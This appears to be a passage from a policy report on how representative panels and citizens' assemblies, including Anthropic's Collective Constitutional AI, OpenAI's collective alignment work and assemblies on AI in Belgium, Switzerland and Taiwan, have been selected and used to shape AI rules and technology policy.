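Population figures often don't exist for complicated combinations of characteristics, but organisers can still set quotas for the few combinations that matter most. Flanigan and colleagues give the example of urban Democrats, rural Democrats, urban Republicans and rural Republicans. Spada and Peixoto describe a practice in which organisers balance on all combinations of two or three characteristics and adjust the others only loosely. Age and education with five categories each, plus gender with two, would make 50 combinations, so a panel of 50 would have one person for each. But one person gives little idea of what others with the same combination think, and if that person drops out, the panel has nobody from that group.

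The lottery can help with the remaining combinations. De Azevedo and Gölz measured how much knowing one characteristic of a panel member reveals about another. On a scale where zero means that the two are unrelated, the typical score in 39 real pools was 0.168 for Leximin, 0.143 for maximum-entropy selection and 0.145 for the version that combines both methods. Characteristics were therefore more closely linked in Leximin's panels, as in the panel of graduate women and non-graduate men. A low score shows that a panel is varied, but not that it matches the population, where characteristics are also related. In many countries, for example, older people are less likely to have degrees.

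De Azevedo and Gölz ran 554 tests in which they removed the quotas for one characteristic. Leximin usually matched maximum-entropy selection only when a simple random draw from the pool would have easily met the missing quotas. Organisers who have to shorten their list should therefore drop characteristics on which the pool is close to the population. If they drop one on which the pool is skewed, they can't rely on the other quotas to correct the skew.

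### Being present and being heard

Some researchers think better quotas are only part of the answer. EU-CIEMBLY, an EU-funded project on citizens' assemblies, is concerned with intersectionality, the way disadvantages such as racism, poverty and disability combine to create barriers that none of them creates alone. A disabled migrant who works nights may need transport, an interpreter and an unusual timetable before she can take part. A panel could meet its quotas for disability and migration without including anyone who works nights or faces her combination of problems.

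CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) describes the project's policy brief, which recommends treating intersectionality as a continuous practice "rather than a recruitment checkbox". Organisers would provide childcare, transport and digital training, and keep checking whether members can participate fully. Facilitators would learn to notice who holds power in a discussion and to value different ways of speaking.

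The project designed three pilot assemblies. One, in Colchester, England, finished in early 2026, and affected communities helped set its agenda. Another, a national pilot, is testing different ways to recruit people and choose content. The third brings together people from across Europe who are deeply affected by insecure housing. It isn't meant to represent the public as a whole, so its recommendations would show what those people want rather than what Europeans in general want. CORDIS describes how the pilots work but not whether they changed who spoke or what the assemblies decided, so the case for these methods is still mainly theoretical.

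### Extra seats for small groups

Oversampling means giving a group more places than its share of the population. Climate Assembly UK selected 105 people to match the population and added five more partly to oversample. Northern Ireland got four members instead of about three, because a single illness could otherwise have left it poorly represented. The organisers also reserved one in five invitations for the most deprived areas, where they expected fewer replies. Citizens' assemblies in Warsaw, Wrocław and Poznań went further by giving districts seats in proportion to the square root of their population, so a district with four times as many people got only about twice as many seats.

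The Conversation's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* argues that democratic equality does not require groups to have seats in proportion to their numbers. That is reasonable for a discussion, where a lone member may struggle to be heard, but in a vote the extra seats can change the result. Suppose a minority makes up 1% of the public but has 10 seats on a panel of 100. If 90% of the minority and 48% of everyone else support a rule, public support is 48.4%, but expected support on the panel is 52.2%, enough to pass a rule that most of the public does not support.

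A company can get the benefits without this problem by recruiting extra raters from the minority and giving each of their answers less weight in the overall result. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 raters belong to the 1% minority. Each of them gets a weight of 0.1 and everyone else gets 1.1. The effective sample size for the whole public falls only from 1,000 to about 917, while the margin of error for the minority is about 10 points, instead of 31 with the ten members a proportional sample would include. An assembly can't easily do this, because members expect their votes to count equally, but it can publish how different groups voted.

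### Who draws up the list

Spada and Peixoto ask who should choose the characteristics, and whether the list should extend to personality, past political activity or styles of decision-making. No answer is neutral, and the choice of characteristics can change the result. When Pew Research Center added political characteristics to its weights, support for Obama's health care law fell from a majority to a minority. An organiser who had seen both figures could have picked the more convenient one and defended it on technical grounds.

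A quota that allows a range of seats also leaves room for discretion. Flanigan and colleagues point out that if 18% of people are not very concerned about climate change, a lottery could meet a quota of 16 to 20 seats out of 100 by always choosing panels with exactly 16 such people. Requiring exactly 18 would prevent this, but would also rule out many otherwise good panels. They suggest keeping the range and requiring the average across all possible panels to be 18.

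Organisers can limit their own discretion by publishing the list of characteristics, the population figures and the reasons for each choice before they see the pool. People outside the organisation, including members of affected groups, could help draw up the list. But publishing the quotas early makes it easier for people to work out which false answers would improve their chances, so organisers may want to wait until registration has closed.

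### Sensitive data

Privacy law makes some of the most useful characteristics the hardest to collect. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may not process information about ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories cover party and disability, and probably an opinion on abortion too. Age, gender, education, income and region are not restricted in this way, although they are still personal data.

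Consent makes balancing on sensitive characteristics possible, but people must be free to refuse, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree. A member of a persecuted religion, for example, has good reason to choose "Prefer not to say". Organisers can leave such people outside the quotas, as Sana and colleagues did, but then they don't know whether the panel properly represents the group.

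The GDPR also requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, which is another reason to keep the list short. Removing names gives limited protection when the list is long. If 1,000 raters were spread evenly over 16,384 combinations of characteristics, about 94% would have a combination that nobody else shared. Real people cluster in common combinations, so the true figure would be lower, but someone who knew a rater's age, religion, job and marital status might still be able to find her answers. A company can reduce the risk by using the sensitive details to select the panel or calculate weights, then deleting them before it shares the ratings, but outside researchers would then be unable to check the balance.

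## What have AI companies learned from representative panels?

A balanced panel gives a company votes, ratings and suggestions. Staff then have to turn these into rules and train a model on the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their process in enough detail to show where staff made choices that could have changed the result.

### How Anthropic collected rules from the public

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, the 1,002 American adults used a modified version of Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on proposed rules for a chatbot. They could add their own rules only after 30 votes, a delay the organisers hoped would reduce duplicates and nonsense. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.

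The organisers began the list of statements with 21 examples, because participants in earlier trials without examples had been confused about what to propose. Seven of the 21 drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* argues that the examples probably made little difference, since participants eventually had 275 statements to vote on and mainly the earliest voters would have seen the examples. But the examples may still have influenced the kinds of rules people thought to write.

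Staff then removed about three-quarters of the contributed statements for being repetitive, meaningless, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. They reworded statements instead of deleting them where they could. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution could not give the model any means of reporting a crime. That was reasonable in 2023, but some models can now send emails and use websites, so a panel today could have a real choice about whether to adopt that rule.

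### Group-aware consensus

If Anthropic had simply kept the most popular statements, a large group could have outvoted a smaller one every time. Instead, software sorted the participants into groups according to how they had voted, and found two. Each statement then received a score, its group-aware consensus, which is the product of the two groups' levels of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

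Suppose 70% of a panel belongs to group A and 30% to group B. In group A, 95% agree that a model should give verdicts on moral questions, and 80% agree that it should set out the main positions. In group B, 40% agree with the first statement and 75% with the second. Both statements have 78.5% support overall, but multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives the first a score of 0.38 and the second a score of 0.60.

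Neither would have entered Anthropic's public constitution, because the lowest qualifying score was 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needs just over 85% agreement in each to reach that score. A rule with 60% support in both groups scores only 0.36. The method therefore tends to leave out rules on questions that divide the public, and the model's behaviour on those questions depends on broader principles or the rest of its training.

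The method also protects a minority only if its members vote alike and the software identifies them as a group. A minority with ten members on this panel would probably be counted as part of one of the two larger groups. With three groups instead of two, a statement would need about 90% support in each to reach the same score.

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so staff took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They thought training was more likely to work if the two constitutions were similar in length. That made sense for an experiment, but it meant that the length of a company document determined how many of the public's ideas were included. The paper mentions the alternative of keeping every statement and using the higher-scoring ones more often in training.

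Chance could also have affected which statements qualified. The 275 statements received an average of at most about 139 votes each. If that many votes were split equally between two groups that agreed with a statement at the same rate, a score near the cut-off would have a margin of error of about 0.10. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close enough to the cut-off that chance could have put them on either side.

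Finally, staff reworded the statements as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They also merged similar statements, because repeating an idea gives it more influence in training. Anthropic's own constitution did repeat ideas, and used the word "harmless" six times.

### What the public constitution changed

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution, keeping the data, number of training steps and random seeds the same. Any systematic difference between the models should therefore come from the constitutions. But staff edited the panel's statements, so the experiment cannot separate their influence from the panel's. Nobody ran a second panel to see whether it would write similar rules.

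About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's focused more on what to avoid. Panel members mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart.

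The two models did almost equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information. For example, a model might be told about a young man and an old man and asked which of them is forgetful. The unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The improvement was relatively large for disability, which fits the panel's emphasis on accessibility.

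However, the public model scored 2 to 3 points lower on OpinionQA, which measures how closely a model's answers match American political opinion in polls. It scored lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The paper attributes this to the public model declining more often to give a political opinion, probably because its constitution told it to be impartial. People who answer polls usually do give an opinion, so declining lowers the score.

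Suppose 55% of Americans support a policy and 45% oppose it, but nearly all of them want chatbots to stay out of the argument. A model that declines to take a side does what they want, but its answers don't match their opinions. OpinionQA measures whether a model's answers match public opinion, whereas the panel had decided how a model should behave. The same caution may also have improved the bias scores, because BBQ rewards a model for answering that it doesn't have enough information.

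When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But most people would have noticed little difference between the two. The largest gap when human raters compared them was 22 Elo points, which corresponds to one model winning about 53% of the time. Anthropic had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

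In a December 2023 policy note on *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic said that public input could reveal blind spots in a model's design. Disability seems to have been one of them. According to its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights that it had taken from this research. The panel's input therefore changed a product, though the change was small given that the panel had supplied 95 ideas.

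### OpenAI compares its rules with people's choices

OpenAI formed a "Collective Alignment" team to continue the work of its 2023 grant programme. The team began with pilot studies of about 1,000 people. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI credits the pilots with some changes to the Spec but acknowledges that they did not yet reflect a broad range of views.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries for a fuller exercise, published in August 2025. About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

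Participants each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, rather than reviewing the Model Spec. OpenAI had selected the prompts because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. A language model had written the answers from different points of view, so participants could choose between values, whereas many of PRISM's raters had to choose between very similar answers.

To find out whether the participants agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the document to GPT-5 Thinking and told it to rank the same answers by the document's rules. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Participants disagreed with it mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

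The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, guessing would have scored 50%. The ranker had also been trained on data about human preferences before it was given the Model Spec, so it might have agreed with many participants without it. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affected how the ranker interpreted the text. Running the same model without the Model Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the Model Spec.

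### How disagreements became proposals

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Model Spec. One was almost entirely automatic:

1. A reasoning model looked for patterns in the cases where participants and the ranker disagreed.
2. It proposed new wording for the Model Spec.
3. The ranker applied the new wording to the same answers.
4. The system selected proposals that brought the ranker closer to the participants.

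In the other method, a researcher read the participants' choices and wrote proposals, and a reasoning model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automatic method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a person couldn't read everything from a much larger group of participants.

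The automatic method is also partly circular, because the same ranker helps find the disagreements and then evaluates the solutions. A different ranker might apply the rules differently and select other proposals. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they supported the final wording, so neither method confirmed that the proposals matched what people meant.

The proposals then went to internal reviewers, who adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, includes the wording of one adopted change. The old text allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. The new text makes clear that this permission covers content for a broad audience, regardless of topic, politician or party.

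Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because people might use it to target individual voters on a large scale. Participants supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its earlier intentions, but postponed it until it had done more research and product work. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), another summary of the announcement, describes the same three outcomes.

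The adopted change clarified an existing rule, while OpenAI rejected or postponed the two requests that would have given users noticeably more freedom. Caution about political targeting was reasonable, because someone who ranks a single message cannot see what a million such messages would do to an election. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged each answer in isolation, without weighing erotica against children's safety, for example. But it could have explained these risks to the participants and asked them again.

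OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind changes to the Model Spec, and that a model may behave differently from what its designers intended. OpenAI changed these official rules but did not publish a test of how the changes affected its models. Anthropic did train a model on its panel's rules, but it kept most of those rules out of its products.

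### CoVal and the loss of minority views

OpenAI later published much more of what its participants had told it. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. The cleaned dataset has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

CoVal has two versions. CoVal-full keeps criteria that conflict with each other, while CoVal-core keeps up to four criteria per prompt, with high average ratings, that a model can satisfy together. For example, one prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion in the full version, the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and under another it should include relevant Islamic context. The core version omits both and has criteria for a neutral tone and cited facts.

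Hitzig and colleagues admit that the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. Suppose, for example, that 16 people rate the criterion "Stay neutral on abortion". Twelve give it +8 and four give it −10, for an average of +3.5. They rate "Give a verdict on abortion" the opposite way, so it averages −3.5. When researchers build the core version, they turn criteria with negative ratings into things to avoid, so the four people's favourite criterion would become "Do not give a verdict on abortion", the opposite of what they wanted.

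The full version has a different problem, which is that one enthusiastic participant can count as much as 16 people with moderate views. To score a model's answer, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at +5 on average has a value of 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion that a participant wrote has only one rating, because nobody else saw it, but if its author rates it +10, it also has a value of 10.

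Hitzig and colleagues tested the full and core versions on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, matching about three-quarters of its pairwise choices. The two versions did almost equally well, but this is weak evidence that condensing the criteria does no harm, because a test against the group's average choices would hardly be affected by the loss of a minority's views.

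### Forums where participants talk to each other

Participants in both companies' exercises gave their judgments without discussing them. Meta has tried a more deliberative method in its Community Forums, which it runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In a 2023 forum, people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed generative AI. Stanford has since organised a forum with several technology companies.

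These forums use deliberative polling. Participants answer a questionnaire, read briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, then answer the questionnaire again. This lets a company explain risks such as political targeting before it asks for a decision.

To measure the effect of the discussion, researchers also need a control group of similar people who answer both questionnaires without taking part. Suppose support for a neutral answer on abortion rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 53% in the control group. The forum would then account for about 9 points of the 12-point rise, and the other 3 could come from news coverage or answering the same questions twice.

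A change in participants' opinions shows only that the forum affected them. To show that it also affected a product, a company would have to publish the rules it had before the forum, the participants' recommendations and the rules it adopted afterwards. Sponsors also help choose the questions and briefing material, so they can influence opinions before anyone votes.

### The rulebooks of 2026

Anthropic replaced its list of short principles with a much longer document in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges contributions from Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen named outside reviewers, including two members of the Catholic clergy. Such reviewers can offer expertise or point out moral problems that staff missed, but these fifteen are not a cross-section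 of the public.

Anthropic has also consulted far more people than it did in 2023. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many said more time for life outside work. These answers could help the company decide what to build, but they do not settle how a model should respond to a question about abortion. The sample also leaves out everyone who doesn't use Claude, including people who avoid AI because they distrust it.

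OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models' need for good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. An open request like this invites self-selection, and OpenAI made it after writing the text.

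Broad values are also harder for a panel to judge than specific rules. Almost everyone can support "care" while disagreeing about whether a caring model should give a frightened teenager a verdict on abortion. In PRISM, the qualities people rated as important poorly predicted their reasons for choosing an answer. If OpenAI wants to know whether the public supports its five values, it will probably learn more by showing people how a model applies them.

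### Who set the agenda and who held the veto

The table compares the exercises that were meant to influence a written set of rules.

| Exercise | Outsiders consulted | Who set the agenda? | Who had the final say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) | 1,002 US adults | Staff wrote 21 examples; participants wrote most of the rules | Staff, guided by a formula based on votes |
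| OpenAI's collective alignment (2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI chose the prompts; participants could add criteria | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| Claude's constitution (2026) | Fifteen named reviewers | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2026) | Anyone who responds | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Anthropic's 2023 panel had the most control over the agenda, because its members could propose any rule and vote on each other's proposals. OpenAI's participants had less, because the prompts came from parts of the Model Spec that OpenAI considered open to disagreement. A participant who cared about something else had little opportunity to raise it. Participants could introduce new ideas about a prompt in their written criteria, but other participants didn't vote on them.

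In every case the company kept the final decision. OpenAI's own description, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), is that the company writes the Model Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct a model. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, but senior or specialist staff from across the company must approve it. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it was less likely to accept public proposals about rules with higher authority, which users and developers cannot override.

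The Collective Intelligence Project's exercises with Anthropic and OpenAI show that ordinary people can write usable rules and often agree on them. The project's *Alignment Assemblies* page describes this work as evidence that democracy can decide well how to govern AI, but the participants did not govern anything, since the companies were free to ignore them.

Companies could make their vetoes easier to judge, whether or not a veto makes such a panel illegitimate. Before recruiting anyone, a company could promise to publish every proposal that passes an agreed threshold, along with its decision and reasons. It could then ask the same participants whether the final wording reflects what they meant, which OpenAI did not do in 2025. A yes from 80% of them would be much better evidence of public support than 80% agreement with a model's reading of the rules.

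## What have citizens' assemblies achieved on technology and AI?

The members of a citizens' assembly spend days or weeks learning about a question and debating it before they answer, whereas most company panels have asked people for opinions they already held. DemocracyNext puts the usual size of an assembly at 35 to 150 people and counts more than 600 assemblies around the world. Some have led to major changes in the law, but assemblies on AI have had much less influence so far.

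### From question to reply

A typical assembly goes through six stages:

1. A public body sets the question and, ideally, promises to respond to the recommendations.
2. Organisers choose the members by lot.
3. Members hear from experts, campaigners and people with direct experience of the issue, and question them.
4. They discuss the evidence in small groups, where a facilitator tries to give everyone a chance to speak.
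5. They draft recommendations, often with comments from experts.
6. They vote on the drafts and hand the results to the public body, which decides what to do with them.

The wording of an assembly's question can strongly limit the conclusions its members reach. Members asked how AI models should answer questions about abortion can conclude that models should decline to answer, but that conclusion is much harder to reach if they are asked how models can give *more helpful* answers.

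### Ireland and France

Ireland's best-known assembly met in 2016 and 2017, with 99 members and a judge as chair. Parliament asked it to consider the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. After five weekends on the subject, the members voted on precise options, and 64% supported making abortion lawful for any reason. A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations, and the government held a referendum in May 2018. Voters removed the ban by 66.4% to 33.6%, and a new law allowed abortion on request in the first 12 weeks of pregnancy.

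The assembly and the voters answered different questions, although their results look very similar. A random sample of 99 people would also have a margin of error of about 9 points from chance alone. The assembly's main achievement was to give politicians a workable proposal on an issue many of them had avoided.

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked the 150 members of France's climate convention to find fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. He promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. The members produced 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and the government and parliament later weakened or dropped many others. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of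 10 for its handling of their proposals.

The Irish assembly's central recommendation needed one constitutional change, which had a clear procedure. The French proposals affected many ministries and industries, and each could object to the parts that affected it. A broad set of proposals on AI would probably face the same difficulty.

Progress can be slow even when an assembly has a single topic and the president is willing to act. A later French assembly recommended legalising assisted dying, and DemocracyNext reports that Macron wanted a bill by the end of summer 2023. The National Assembly first approved one in May 2025.

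The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published more encouraging figures in 2020. It knew what had happened to the recommendations in 55 cases. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of those cases and none in 11%. But the OECD had collected nearly 300 cases in total, and organisers are probably more likely to keep records of their successes.

Some places require a response to an assembly's recommendations. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 people chosen by lot picks topics for new panels. The regional parliament must debate each panel's recommendations and reply to them, but it can reject them.

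### Assemblies on technology

The table compares seven exercises on digital technology. Not all were full citizens' assemblies.

| Exercise | Members and selection | Question | Main recommendations | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' Biometrics Council, UK (2020–21) | 50, recruited for a mix of backgrounds | When is technology such as facial recognition acceptable? | Stronger laws, an independent regulator, minimum standards | A research institute ran it, so no authority had to reply |
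| European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds (2023) | 150, chosen at random from 27 countries | What should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds"? | Training, certification, regular reviews of EU guidelines | European Commission strategy, July 2023 |
| People's Panel on AI, UK (2023) | About a dozen, chosen by lot | What did members make of the events around the UK's AI Safety Summit? | A global AI body that includes citizens; more public education | A campaign group ran it, so no authority had to reply |
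| Taiwan's alignment assembly (2024) | 447, chosen from people who answered a text message | What should be done about AI-generated scam adverts? | Verify advertisers; make platforms liable for losses | Anti-fraud law, July 2024 |
| Belgian panel on AI (2024) | 60, chosen by lot from 1,170 volunteers | How should AI develop in Europe? | Education, human oversight, action on deepfakes | Handed to politicians as inspiration |
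| Swiss assembly on AI (2025) | 40, chosen by weighted lottery from 177 volunteers | What should be done about AI? | A federal AI office, labels for human work, support for changing careers | A university ran it and addressed the proposals to politicians and society |
| Brussels assembly on digital technology (2026–27) | About 65, chosen by lot | How can the region's digital transition be sustainable and fair? | Due in February 2027 | – |

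Taiwan's assembly has the clearest link to a law. Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what it should do about fraudulent adverts, many of which used deepfakes. It then chose 447 people to discuss the ideas online. Within months, Taiwan had a law that required large platforms to verify their advertisers. As in Ireland, the question was narrow and the government was ready to legislate. But there was already strong pressure to act on fraud, so it is hard to know how much the assembly influenced the law.

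The European Commission says in *Laying the Groundwork for Concrete Action* that its panel's 23 recommendations "directly inspired" its strategy on virtual worlds (simulated places that people can visit online). The page lists a digital identity wallet among the resulting initiatives, although the Commission had proposed such a wallet in 2021, two years before the panel met. Petit and Oleart (2026) found in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the Commission largely kept the panel's input separate from the rest of the strategy, and used it mainly where it supported the Commission's own arguments.

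The Belgian panel came too late to affect the EU's main law on AI. The EU's institutions had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and the panel first met the following February. Press Club Brussels reported that some of the members' main concerns, such as deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, were missing from EU policy or insufficiently covered by it.

Belgium recruited its panel carefully. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) reports that organisers aimed half their 16,200 invitations at people in less favourable economic circumstances. They paid each member €320, arranged childcare and let everyone speak their own language. All 60 members came to the first session and three later dropped out, a much smaller loss than the German nutrition assembly's. Even so, 47% of the panel had higher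 education, compared with a target of 41%.

The Swiss assembly shows how a pool can become less representative at each step. Organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 volunteered. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 49.2% of the volunteers had been to university, compared with 44.0% of all respondents. People on the right of the political scale made up 6.8% of the volunteers and 11.2% of all respondents. The lottery brought the share with a university education down to 37.5%, but raised the share on the right only to 8.1%. The 6,266 people who didn't reply may have differed even more.

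Canada came close to acting on its assemblies' advice. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* describes how a series of assemblies on online expression recommended a digital regulator and an ombudsperson. The government proposed similar bodies in a 2024 bill, which lapsed when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025.

The Brussels assembly is more firmly established because it belongs to a permanent climate assembly with a legal basis. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, reports that its members first met on 10 October. They will consider AI alongside energy use, dependence on technology companies and access to online services, since 40% of the city's residents aged 16 to 74 are digitally vulnerable. Covering all these subjects may leave them little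 time for detailed proposals on AI.

None of these exercises led to a public vote like Ireland's, which made the whole country consider the question. Members of the Belgian panel were surprised by how little interest the media took in them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on small groups chosen by lot and should pay more attention to the lasting publics that shape how people act together.

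### Do members change their minds?

The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and end of the panel. Members scored each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Statement | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
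| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Members also became more confident that people chosen by lot could develop a vision for complex issues (3.8 to 4.4). Their trust in the European institutions hardly changed.

The results don't confirm the organisers' conclusion that citizens' panels transform people's attitudes, because there was no control group. Some members may also have given more favourable answers because they had enjoyed the weekends. The questionnaire measured attitudes but not knowledge, so it can't show whether members came to trust AI because they understood it better. The employment score is particularly odd, since the panel's report warns of job losses and lower pay.

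Better evidence comes from other subjects. In 2019 about 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing issues such as immigration and health care at an event called America in One Room, while a control group of more than 800 only answered the survey questions. Before the discussions, about 80% of the Republicans who took part wanted to require undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there. Afterwards, about 40% did. The control group's opinions changed much less. Participants in such events also tend to score better on factual questions afterwards. Deliberation can change opinions, but the change could depend on which speakers the organisers invite.

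### Who chooses the experts?

Petit and Oleart attended every session of the Belgian and virtual worlds panels and concluded that both served to build support for existing EU policy, a practice they call "citizenwashing".

The first benefit listed in the virtual worlds panel's briefing document was trying on clothes while shopping online. Organisers showed a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without presenting a critical view of it. Members' early questions to experts went unanswered until the end of the first weekend, when an improvised theatre group gave comic answers alongside the real ones. During the last weekend, one member still had to ask what the metaverse was. Of the 23 final recommendations, only one mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties for companies.

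The Belgian panel heard from more than 40 experts, but Petit and Oleart found no trade unions or critical digital rights groups among them. Organisers felt that members had become too negative about AI, so they changed the speakers for the final session to "re-balance" the discussion. The rise in trust is even harder to interpret because members filled in the second questionnaire after hearing those speakers.

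The organisers have a partial defence, because they began with members' own thoughts about AI instead of a prepared briefing, let members choose the topics and asked the experts to respond to them. The final text also describes the power of a few AI companies as a possible danger to democracy, and suggests a robot tax and payments to artists whose work AI systems draw on. This is hard to reconcile with Petit and Oleart's view that calls for private investment and low taxes dominated the economic proposals. Petit and Oleart acknowledge that their method is somewhat subjective, and they could observe only the French-speaking working groups.

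The Swiss assembly had a different conflict of interest, because a university's AI centre hosted it and one of the proposals was long-term research funding. Members may well have wanted this anyway, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. An organiser could test for such influence by running two assemblies on the same question with different hosts and speakers. If they reached similar conclusions, the choice of experts would be less of a concern.

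### Do confident people dominate?

Even on a balanced panel, some members can do most of the talking. One Belgian member agreed with the text but abstained from a final vote because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate.

The voting rule can affect who speaks. In an American experiment published in 2012, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker asked groups of five people to decide how to distribute income. Women who were outnumbered spoke much less than their equal share when the group used majority rule. The gap disappeared when the decision had to be unanimous, probably because the men could no longer ignore them.

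Members of Taiwan's assembly sat at 44 virtual tables of about ten people, and each table could put forward only ideas that everyone there could live with. Tang says an AI system at each table displayed transcripts, encouraged quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. The system may have helped, but Tang doesn't compare these tables with any that lacked it. In Belgium, a test of AI transcription in some working groups was unsuccessful.

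Requiring near-unanimity also makes it hard to put forward a controversial idea. If 5% of people could not accept a proposal and nobody changed their mind, it would pass at about 60% of tables of ten (0.95¹⁰). If 20% could not, it would pass at about 11%. Such a rule works well for scam adverts, which almost everyone dislikes, but most tables would probably put forward nothing on whether a model should give verdicts about abortion.

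Supporters of deliberation have evidence that advantaged participants do not inevitably dominate. In a 2022 analysis of small groups in 21 deliberative polls, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and colleagues found that the groups did not routinely move towards the views of their more advantaged members. Fishkin invented deliberative polling, so he has an interest in the result. The groups also had trained moderators and balanced briefing material, which not every assembly provides.

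### Could a model follow the recommendations?

The Belgian panel's first message was that AI must help people without replacing them. Suppose a manager asks a model to draft all of a company's customer service replies. The model could be freeing staff for harder problems or doing the work of people who are about to lose their jobs. The message is too general to determine what the model should do, so engineers who used it for training would have to supply their own interpretation.

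The Swiss members came closer to a rule for models when they urged people to avoid humanising AI. A company could turn this into an instruction that a model must not claim to have feelings, but it would still have to decide whether the model may express sympathy to someone who is grieving. In the survey that preceded the assembly, 90% of respondents wanted AI systems always to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. That rule is clearer, and engineers could easily test whether a model follows it.

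The Belgian panel was vague partly because its organisers asked for a broad vision, fearing that technical recommendations would soon be out of date. Ireland's assembly shows that ordinary people can make detailed decisions when given a detailed ballot. Its members voted separately on different reasons for an abortion and on how late in pregnancy it should be lawful for each reason.

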